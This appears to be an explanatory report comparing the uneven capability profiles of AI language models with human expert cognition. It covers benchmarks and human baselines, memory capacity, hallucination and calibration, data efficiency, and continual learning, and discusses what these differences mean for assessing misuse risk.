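# How AI capability profiles differ from human expert cognition, and what the differences imply for risk

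## What is compared: human experts, AI models and their capability profiles

A capability profile is the pattern of a system's strengths and weaknesses across many abilities, rather than one overall score. Developers and journalists more often describe an artificial intelligence (AI) model by a single grade taken from human careers, such as a "PhD-level" assistant, a junior researcher or a skilled hacker. The single-expert analogy means judging an AI system's usefulness or danger as if it were one human expert of a given grade. The analogy is convenient and sometimes gives the right answer, but it assumes that a model's abilities come in the same combinations as a person's. Two events in the autumn of 2026 show how badly that assumption can fail.

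On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct, although several found it close to unreadable, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Eleven weeks later, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 leading models on 544 prompts that people find easy. One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company get it wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right every time across a family of four related prompts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2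 Astra did best, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

This contrast compares an internal OpenAI research model, which produced the proof, with a set of comparable products, and nobody has shown both results in a single model. Kelly and colleagues also chose their starting prompts partly for "shock value", so the exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

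Models' abilities are also uneven within mathematics. In August 2026, after OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models were still not better than all humans at all of mathematics. If they were, he reasoned, they would already have produced many more results, because they work so fast. He expected the post to date quickly, and it did. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* soon reported that several hundred more open problems had been solved. This weakens his argument, though solving many problems does not establish that models are good at every kind of problem.

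Serious harm usually requires a threat chain, a sequence of steps that must all succeed. A person who can manage the hardest step can generally manage the easy ones too, so an assessor who knows a person's level of expertise can infer a good deal about how they would do on the whole chain. That inference is unsafe for an AI model, which may match experts on tests but fail at steps they would find easy. The assessor may therefore overestimate the danger, but may also underestimate it, because an AI system, unlike an expert, may be thousands of copies working at the same time.

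### Human expertise

People build expertise slowly, and mostly in one field. The classic evidence comes from *Perception in Chess*, by William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973), in which a master, a strong club player and a beginner saw positions from real games for five seconds each and then tried to rebuild them. On a first look at a middle-game position, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. The master therefore did better on real positions because he saw familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks, while the beginner saw single pieces. His memory was no better in general. In a companion article, Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of these patterns and needs about ten years to learn them.

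Chunks matter because people can hold and manipulate only a few items in mind at once, a capacity called working memory. Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) reviewed experiments that kept people from rehearsing or regrouping the material, and put the limit at about four chunks. Experts have the same limit as beginners, but each of their chunks contains more information.

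An expert also has tacit knowledge, which is skill that comes from practice and is hard to write down, such as recognising that a cell culture is about to fail. Examinations rarely test this knowledge, but they still work reasonably well for people because a candidate who passes has normally spent years in the field and picked up much of it there.

### AI models, instances and systems

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind today's chatbots, learns differently from a human expert. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, determine what it knows and does. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes training as a series of small corrections. The model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the weights to make the missing word more probable, and the process repeats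 over an enormous body of text.

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) demonstrates the method on a small scale with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. He writes each solution as a "sentence" in a language of 17 symbols. The first 16 symbols give the starting board, and the rest record which tile moves. A model that predicts the next symbol is in effect choosing the next move, although nobody has told it the rules. Commercial models receive further training, in which human workers choose between candidate answers. In reinforcement learning, the model also works through thousands of problems and learns which methods lead to a right answer. The Indian Express explains that this technique suits subjects like mathematics.

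Once training ends, a model's weights normally stay the same while people use it. Anything it learns during a particular job has to fit into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (word pieces). In-context learning means learning a task from that text without changing the weights, and it lasts only as long as the text does. Continual learning means keeping and building on what one learns during use, as a person does on the job. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that deployed models lack continual learning in its human form, and models that are updated repeatedly tend to lose what they learned earlier.

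A company can run the same weights many times. Each running session is an instance, or copy, with its own text to work on. An agent is an instance that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. An AI system is a model together with its tools, instructions and permissions, and all the instances running for one purpose.

A capability profile describes a system rather than a model alone, because the same model can perform differently in different software environments. ShellBench tests agents on everyday jobs involving emails, calendars, receipts and the like. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% on it in one environment and 38.1% in another, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. The ranking also changed, with GPT-6 Astra beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the first environment and trailing it in the second.

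Exams designed for people work poorly for such systems. The Yale Review essay points out that these exams rest on unstated assumptions, including that the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet. A model's pass shows that it can answer the questions, but is much weaker evidence than a person's pass of skills the exam did not test.

### Choosing the human baseline

"Human level" means little unless it is clear which humans are meant and what conditions they work under. The baseline may be an average adult, a specialist, a specialist with the usual tools and colleagues, or a team.

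Margondai and colleagues discuss a 2025 preprint from a Microsoft-affiliated group in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, the cases were extreme, and the researchers did not let the physicians use search engines or consult colleagues. In a hospital, doctors with such a patient would look things up and call in a specialist. The 20% measures how generalists perform without that help, and the study leaves open whether the system would beat an ordinary consultation.

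Some datasets let a reader compare a model with more than one human baseline. *FlowBench* (2026) contains spatial questions about real scenes. Even at a low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relations (such as which object is closer to another) and 85.6% of questions that depend on a distance threshold. The human participants, pooled, scored 87.2% and 71.3%, so the model is clearly ahead of one typical person. But where two people had answered the same question, at least one of them was right 91% of the time, which is between the model's two scores. The model would therefore lose most of its lead against a pair who could always tell which of them was right. Real pairs cannot always tell, and people and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only indicative.

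ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, leaves even more room for choice in setting the human baseline. Margondai and colleagues report that 62% of 13,405 human attempts succeeded, yet nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person. A system that scored 80% would therefore be well above the success rate of individual attempts but well below the share of puzzles the group solved collectively.

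Expert baselines vary as well. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, specialists with doctorates scored 65%, or 74% after the test's makers discounted errors that the specialists themselves identified. Stanford's 2026 AI Index uses an expert baseline of 81.2%, according to R&D World. Models reached 93% in 2025, which is above all three baselines, but for a while a model could score above one and below another. The time allowed can also reverse a result. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best agents in the 2025 AI Index scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans outscored the agents two to one with 32 hours.

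Broad surveys inherit all these choices. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with people across many visual abilities, using whatever human scores the makers of each benchmark had reported. Astra scored 86.0 on medical image understanding, where people scored 45.5, but 23.8 on microscopy and pathology, where people scored 82.0. Much of that swing must come from the tasks, but some may come from which people took each test.

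When assessing risk, the most useful baseline is usually the person who might attempt the harm, with the books, software and accomplices they already have. Uplift measures how much AI help raises that person's chance of succeeding at a task, compared with the help otherwise available. A model can give a specialist little uplift even if it beats specialists on a test, and it can give a novice a great deal even if it scores below them.

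### Where the comparison comes from

Researchers were listing differences between human and digital minds well before there were models to measure. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, sorted them into four groups. One group is hardware advantages, which include faster thinking and greater parallel power. Even a 10% edge in speed adds up to more than an extra month of thinking each year. Sotala cautioned that Amdahl's law limits the gain from parallel power. If a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). With *f* at 0.9, a thousand processors make the task just under ten times faster, because the remaining tenth still has to run in sequence.

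The self-improvement group covers better algorithms, new mental modules and a motivational system without boredom or fatigue. The first cooperative advantage is copying. A person needs two or three decades before doing productive work, while a new copy of a digital mind needs only more hardware. Copies with a shared goal would also avoid the free-riding that weakens large human groups, and could pass on a skill as soon as one of them had mastered it. The last group consists of human handicaps. One is directly relevant to the single-expert analogy, since people tend to imagine non-human minds as human ones even after being told not to.

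Parts of this list describe today's models well, especially copying and the absence of fatigue. Other parts depend, as Sotala acknowledged, on minds being easy to understand and modify, and nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. The list also covers almost only advantages, so it is little help in describing a digital mind that has several of them but still makes simple mistakes, such as miscounting coffee mugs.

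In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described an experiment with 758 consultants, some of whom worked with GPT-4. When tasks were within the model's abilities, the consultants using it completed 12.2% more of them and worked 25.1% faster than those without AI, according to Gupta's *A Gold-Medal Mathematician That Can't Read a Clock*. On a task that the researchers designed to lie outside those abilities, consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without AI. The two kinds of task were similarly difficult for a person. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the uneven boundary between them the "jagged technological frontier".

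In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote of "jagged intelligence", applying to minds a word that had described tasks. In a post quoted by The Indian Express, he said that AI models do some things extremely well by human standards but "fail catastrophically (again by human standards)" at others, and that it is not always obvious which is which. In people, he added, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. Jaggedness in this sense is how far a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the human pattern, and researchers have since tried to express it as an index.

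A single failure is weak evidence about a model's capability profile. Early in 2026, a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. R&D World reports a test of 53 models in which 42 recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. IBM's magazine objected that the episode reflects the ambiguity of the question as much as any weakness in reasoning. Evidence from failures also becomes outdated. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that findings about what models cannot do almost always concern models that have since been replaced, and that each new model needs a fresh test. According to Mint, five years before the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI's researchers celebrated a model that scored 55% on school arithmetic problems, on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%.

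Some scholars reject altogether the idea that a language model is like an individual mind. The Yale Review essay compares it instead to a library, a market or a printing press, a technology through which people reach what others have accumulated. This comparison explains the breadth of a model's knowledge better than a comparison with an expert does. It fits agents less well, because they pursue goals through a series of actions, which a library does not do.

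### Five dimensions

Both pictures are too coarse for estimating danger, so it helps to separate five differences. Knowledge concerns how many fields a model covers and how accurately. Learning concerns how much experience a person or a model needs to acquire a new skill, and how much of that skill they retain. Memory and endurance concern what each can keep track of and for how long. For models, this is usually measured by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length here means the time a skilled human would need. Copies and speed concern what many instances achieve together, which depends on how far the work can be divided and on correlated errors, the mistakes that several instances or models tend to make on the same questions. Unevenness concerns how well success at one task predicts success at the next, which may matter more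 for a threat chain than any single score.

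## Breadth and accuracy of knowledge

Breadth is the most visible of the five differences. A chatbot can competently answer questions about tax law, soil chemistry and Hungarian grammar, a range no human consultant could match. The reliability of its answers depends on how training stores facts in the model's weights, and especially on how often each fact appeared in the training text.

### How one model comes to cover many fields

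Training stores facts through the same weight changes that teach a model everything else. Each time the text states that the capital of Australia is Canberra, training changes a great many weights slightly to make "Canberra" more probable, and these changes add up with repetition. Much of this knowledge is stored in the model's feed-forward layers, large blocks of weights that Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes as key-value memories. Words that match a stored pattern (the key) trigger a signal (the value) that makes certain next words more probable. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues located one such association and edited the weights of a single layer, which made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

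Language models store more knowledge when their training text repeats each fact more often. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies with random birth dates, universities and employers, so that the models had to memorize the details and could not infer them. The models stored roughly 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 1 bit after 100 exposures. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a parameter is a single weight. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, but adding a special marker at the start of each useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two.

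People specialise mainly because they run out of time. If expertise takes about ten years, as Chase and Simon estimated for chess, expertise in a hundred fields would take a thousand years, less any time saved where the fields overlap. Developers avoid this limit by splitting the training text among thousands of processors, which work on law, chemistry and grammar at once and combine their corrections in one set of weights. Every copy of the model has these weights, and so has what was learned in every field.

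### How much a person and a model can store

The best-known estimate of human memory comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) put the information that an adult retains from experience at around a billion bits. He analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and later took sensitive tests, often multiple choice. Comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen the material separated memory from sensible guessing. According to *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988), people retained nearly two bits per second whatever the material. At that rate, seventy years of sixteen waking hours a day would give about three billion bits before forgetting, which Landauer also took into account.

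He checked the total using other methods. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, report that he counted 10 to 14 bits for each item in a recognition test and 30 to 50 bits for each word a person knew. His estimates were all near a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. He replied to a detailed critique of the method, and Merkle considers the figure accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

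Estimates of how many bits a model can store per parameter vary with the method. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar experiment on a different family of models and found only about 0.8. Many companies keep the size of their models secret, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Multiplying each estimate by that parameter count gives the following totals.

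| Source of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Total for 2.8 trillion parameters | Multiple of Landauer's billion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 2.2 trillion bits | 2,200 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 2.8 trillion bits | 2,800 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 5.6 trillion bits | 5,600 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 10.1 trillion bits | 10,100 |

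Kimi K3's weights could hold at most between two thousand and ten thousand times as much as Landauer estimated that a person demonstrably retains. This ratio compares a model's maximum capacity with what people actually remember. For the brain's capacity, Mollica and Piantadosi cite an upper bound of ten trillion bits, estimated from its number of synapses, which is about the same as the highest total in the table. Landauer speculated that people recall facts so flexibly because their brains have far more capacity than their memories need.

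Other omissions affect both sides of the comparison. Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure physical skills such as riding a bicycle, and a model's weights have to hold grammar and methods of reasoning as well as facts. The extrapolation is also large, since the biggest model that Morris and colleagues measured had 6.9 million parameters, about 400,000 times fewer than Kimi K3. Compressing the weights also reduces capacity, which dropped to 0.7 bits per parameter when Allen-Zhu and Li stored each weight in four bits.

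Testing what models can recall is more informative, and closer to what Landauer did with people. Bojie Li asked 201 models 1,400 factual questions, in seven tiers from well known to very obscure. Among 93 open models of known size, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Newer models did not do measurably better than older ones of the same size. Reasoning before answering added 2.3 points on average but nothing on the most obscure tier, because facts such as the year a particular museum opened can't be deduced. The total number of parameters also predicted knowledge better than the number in use at any moment, which can be far smaller. DeepSeek reports 1.6 trillion total parameters for its V4 Pro, with 49 billion in use at any moment.

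Even the strongest models correctly answered only 22% to 28% of the most obscure questions, and they probably got some of those right by luck. Many of these questions were about computer scientists with few citations, and a correct answer had to give the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author. A colleague in the same department could easily answer such a question. People know a great deal about their immediate surroundings that is rarely written down, and calculations of storage capacity don't include this knowledge.

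### Tests of expert knowledge

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA as a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions were meant to be ones that a search engine would not help with. Skilled people from other fields spent over 30 minutes on average on each question, with unrestricted use of the web, and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Specialists got 65% right, and the difference reflects their years in the field. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, slightly above the non-specialists.

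Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that by June 2026 Anthropic's latest models had reached 94% on GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions, and that the company considered the test saturated. The specialists' 65%, often used for comparison, comes from a broader set of questions. Diamond includes only questions that both specialists who checked them answered correctly, so another specialist would probably score higher on it than on the broader set. The models' lead is real but smaller than the usual comparison suggests.

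A score can also depend on which questions the model refuses. In a run by the testing company Vals AI, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when an older model answered the questions it refused. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score fell to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. For assessing risk, the higher score is closer to what someone could get from the developer's models if the safeguards failed, and the lower score is closer to what an ordinary user gets from Fable 5 alone.

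Humanity's Last Exam is much broader. Nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions wrote its questions, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*. The published version has 2,500 questions. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) gives examples ranging from translating a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone to counting the tendons supported by a particular hummingbird bone. In early 2025 GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, according to SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026). OpenAI's o1 led with 8.3%. By 12 February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record at 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Claude Fable 5 later reached 53% despite refusing 9% of the questions.

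Part of that rise comes from how the exam's makers chose the questions. They tried each one on leading models and dropped it if a model got it right, which pushed the first scores close to zero. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the exam's official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists both GPQA Diamond and the full exam as legacy tests, and uses a version of the exam called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

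Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, but it names no source for the figure. Suppose the exam covered a hundred fields of equal size, and one of these experts took all of it but outside her own field could only guess at the multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam, so with five options each she would score about 6% overall, nearly all of it by luck. o1 already scored higher than that at launch, which shows how rare such breadth is in one person. A panel with one expert for each field, which a well-staffed university could assemble, would score about 90%, well above Fable 5. To find out whether a model can replace a particular specialist, an assessor would need scores for that specialist's field alone.

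Scale AI warns that even a high score would show only expert-level performance on closed questions and would not by itself suggest an ability to do research. The Virology Capabilities Test was an attempt to measure a further skill, laboratory troubleshooting.

### Does breadth lead to discoveries?

Facts from separate literatures can be more valuable when combined. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose their blood supply in the cold, described thick blood and sticky platelets, while papers on fish oil described the opposite effects. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in patients with the primary form of the condition. A model trained on both literatures has both sets of facts in its weights, so it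 seems reasonable to expect many discoveries of this kind.

In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models that had memorised so much of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person with the same memory would have noticed some.

A model that knows two facts may still never connect them. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them worthless, and a model works only with what its current text brings up. The essayist Gwern Branwen suggested in 2025 that developers let models spend idle time sampling pairs of ideas and discarding the dull ones, much as a person's mind wanders. Recall also depends on the direction of the question. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but name the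 celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. A researcher who could answer the first question would nearly always be able to answer the second.

By the autumn of 2026, Patel's premise no longer held for mathematics. OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes proof and solutions to hundreds of other open problems. Kelly and colleagues describe the Navier–Stokes work as AI-assisted, formally verified progress, meaning that a computer program has checked the logic. OpenAI released its manuscripts on the other problems before outside mathematicians had verified all of them, so the number of claimed solutions may fall.

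Even if every proof is correct, the results are stronger evidence of mathematical ability than of breadth. People had already posed these problems, whereas nobody had asked Swanson's question before he did. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could explain the success without any help from distant fields, and so could the speed at which a model tries different approaches. Models can now make discoveries, but nobody has shown that their breadth is the reason. To find out in these cases, mathematicians would have to trace where the decisive ideas came from, which is hard to do with a proof as difficult to read as the Navier–Stokes one. In medicine, a promising connection also has to hold up in an experiment, and knowing more papers does not shorten a clinical trial.

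### Confident errors on rare facts

For years, Bojie Li and a few colleagues asked each new model about the USTC Hackergame, a hacking contest at Li's university whose challenges have eccentric Chinese titles. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the titles. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. Someone without the official list would have had trouble telling which answer was accurate.

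Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that some invention follows from the statistics of training, even if the training text contains no errors. A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match the actual frequencies. Take facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people, and suppose that a fifth of the birthday mentions in the training text are of birthdays that appear only once. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this share is also an estimate of how often new text would mention a birthday that the training text lacked. A calibrated model must therefore give about a fifth of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It has no means of telling which dates are right, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so nearly all of that fifth goes to false statements. Roughly,

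*h* ≥ *s* − *m*,

where *h* is the share of such statements that are false, *s* is the share of mentions that appear once and *m* is the model's departure from calibration. The full result has some further small terms.

The bound applies to a model that always produces an answer. Kalai and colleagues pointed out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model can also say "I don't know", and argued that models seldom do because of how tests are usually scored. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model a threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error, which is nine points at a threshold of 0.9. A guess then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points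 on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*.

Recent models offer some support for this account. Scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus on Bojie Li's questions fell from 73.5% for version 4.6 to 61.9% for version 4.8. Li attributes the fall mostly to more frequent refusals, which were scored the same as wrong answers, rather than to lost knowledge. Adding even a mild penalty for wrong answers largely reversed the models' order. Training can evidently make a model more cautious, but a more cautious model does not necessarily refuse the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

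Models have been poorly calibrated in tests. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models mostly stated 80% to 100% confidence regardless of how accurate they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, the first models tested had calibration errors above 70%. To calculate this error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were correct, and take the root mean square of the gaps. A model that claimed 90% confidence throughout and got 8% right would have an error of 82 points. The exam makes models look worse than ordinary questions would, because its makers kept the questions that models got wrong. The error also shrinks as scores rise, even if stated confidence stays the same. A model that claimed 90% confidence and got 53% right would have an error of 37 points, without being any better at recognizing its own limits.

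AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis now includes in its main index, avoids the selection problem. It subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero. When the company introduced the test in November 2025, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, only three models scored above zero, and the highest score was 4.8.

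People are overconfident too. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported in 1977 that people who gave odds of a million to one that their answer to a general-knowledge question was right were still wrong several times in a hundred. Weather forecasters do much better, probably because they learn the next day whether it rained. Specialists who get regular feedback on their work can also develop a fair sense of where their competence ends. A model may write just as fluently about a subject on which its knowledge is poor, and novices are the users most likely to rely on it there and the least able to spot an invented detail. Someone attempting a difficult procedure could lose weeks to a single false value that a specialist would have caught immediately.

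## How fast people and models learn

Specialists can learn skills they lack, and to some extent so can models. Which of them learns faster depends on whether we compare the number of examples needed, the calendar time taken, how much of the skill remains after the task, or how quickly the skill spreads to others. People acquire a language from far fewer words than models do, and they retain more of what they learn on the job. Models finish learning sooner, and one round of training gives the skill to every copy.

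### Examples needed

According to Margondai and colleagues, children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, and language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Recent models exceed that range. DeepSeek reports training V4 Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reports about 36 trillion for its 2025 Qwen3 models. At three-quarters of a word per token, DeepSeek's figure is about 24 trillion words, or 240,000 times the child's total. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the model's text covers many languages, a lot of code and most professions, and no child learns all of that.

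Since 2023 Alex Warstadt and colleagues have run the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to find out how much text a model needs to learn a language. Entrants train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech and children's stories. The winning design in 2023 outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. But Margondai and colleagues conclude from the competition that even purpose-built systems rarely match models trained on large amounts of data. The tests mostly cover grammar and simple comprehension, so a good score is only weak evidence that 100 million words would be enough to learn chemistry or law. Many entrants also trained their models on the same text far more times than a child hears the same sentences, and from 2025 the organisers allowed only ten passes through the text.

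Counting only words may exaggerate how much more data models need than children, because children also learn through their senses. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the optic nerves. That is 50 times his figure of 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes for a training text of ten trillion tokens. It would still be about 16 times as much data as DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens.

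Most of what reaches the eyes is repetition, though, and Landauer's experiments suggest that people retain only about two bits per second. Children born blind receive none of this visual data, and most still learn to speak fluently. When the BabyLM organisers added a track with images in 2024, no entry beat their baseline models. This result is weak evidence about childhood, because the models received a fixed set of pictures, while a child chooses what to look at and handle. The Yale Review essay emphasises this difference, describing people as active seekers of information who constantly intervene in the world. A learner probably gains more from an example chosen to settle a question than from one that happens to come next in a file.

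Evolution is another possible source of data. The human genome has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and chimpanzees, which don't learn to talk, share most of it. The genome is too small to hold anything like a training text, but it could encode a good method of learning and some expectations about objects, space and other people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepted in 2025 that evolution might explain why people learn so efficiently to see and walk, but he doubted that it could explain mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped how people learn them. He said, in a remark quoted by The Yale Review, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, the human advantage in data efficiency extends to professional skills, which matter more than walking in most threat chains.

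### Learning from the context window

Models need more data than people but process it much faster. DeepSeek trained an earlier model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months. A child who hears 100 million words by the age of thirteen hears an average of about 1.3 million every two months.

In-context learning is even faster because it requires no training run. An early test used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave several models a word list, a few hundred translated sentences and passages from a grammar book, and asked them to translate new sentences.

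Software first splits the materials and the new sentence into tokens, and the model converts each token into a list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention calculates how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one and mixes in information from the most relevant. As a result, the numbers for a Kalamang word in the new sentence reflect its entry in the word list and the example sentences that contain it. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token of the translation, and the software adds it to the text and repeats the process. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues identified small circuits that do part of this work. When the current token has appeared earlier, these circuits make the token that followed it more likely to come next.

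Tanzer and colleagues scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters they shared with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, while a person who learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google gave the whole book to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had a much longer context window, and reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as the person. A model can process a grammar of several hundred pages in minutes, while a person needs many hours to study one.

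Seth Aycock and colleagues then removed different parts of the book and found that nearly all the benefit came from its translated example sentences and very little from its grammar explanations. The models of 2024 had therefore learned Kalamang mostly by imitation. A person can also read a rule and apply it to a sentence unlike any of the examples. Newer models, which reason at length before answering, may use the explanations better.

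### Retention after the task

When the session ends, the software discards the numbers it calculated from the grammar book, so the model won't be able to use Kalamang the next day unless someone supplies the materials again. People forget too, but much more slowly. In 1984 Harry Bahrick tested 733 people on Spanish that they had learned at school up to fifty years earlier. They had lost a good deal in the first three to six years, but what was left remained stable for decades.

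An agent can preserve what it has learned by writing notes to a file and reading them in later sessions. Notes are a poor substitute for tacit knowledge because they can hold only lessons the agent can put into words. They also take up space in the context window, and models become less accurate as the text in it grows. A mistaken guess, once written down, can misdirect every later session. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that gives each note a confidence rating from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for a rule it has confirmed repeatedly. A separate process revises the notes at regular intervals and after each lost game or completed level.

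The alternative is to store the lesson in the weights, but the same weights are responsible for many skills. Training on a new job moves them in the direction that reduces errors on that job. For a small step of size *η*, the effect on an older skill is approximately

Δ*L*<sub>old</sub> ≈ −*η* (*g*<sub>old</sub> · *g*<sub>new</sub>),

where *L*<sub>old</sub> is the model's error on the old skill and each *g* is the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase that error or the new job's error fastest. If the two directions are similar, the product is positive and practice on the new job improves the old skill. If they conflict, the product is negative and the old skill gets worse. Ordinary training takes no account of this, because it calculates errors only on the new material. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting. Developers can prevent much of it by mixing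 old training material with the new, at the cost of processing the old material again with every update.

In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta measured how much a model forgets when it learns new facts. When they taught it the facts by adjusting all its weights, its score on a set of older questions fell by 89%. The score fell by 71% with a popular method that trains only a small number of added weights. Their own method uses a model with a large bank of memory slots and changes only the slots that the new facts activate unusually strongly. With this method the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. In the same year, Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then trained it on them. The model could then answer 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone.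 Repeated updates still made it forget some of what it had learned earlier. Both experiments tested facts from short texts, which are very different from the judgement a person acquires in a year on the job.

### Unfamiliar environments

People also have to learn in situations that nobody has explained to them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI, built ARC-AGI-3 to test this kind of learning. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation wrote that it expected the test to allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn.

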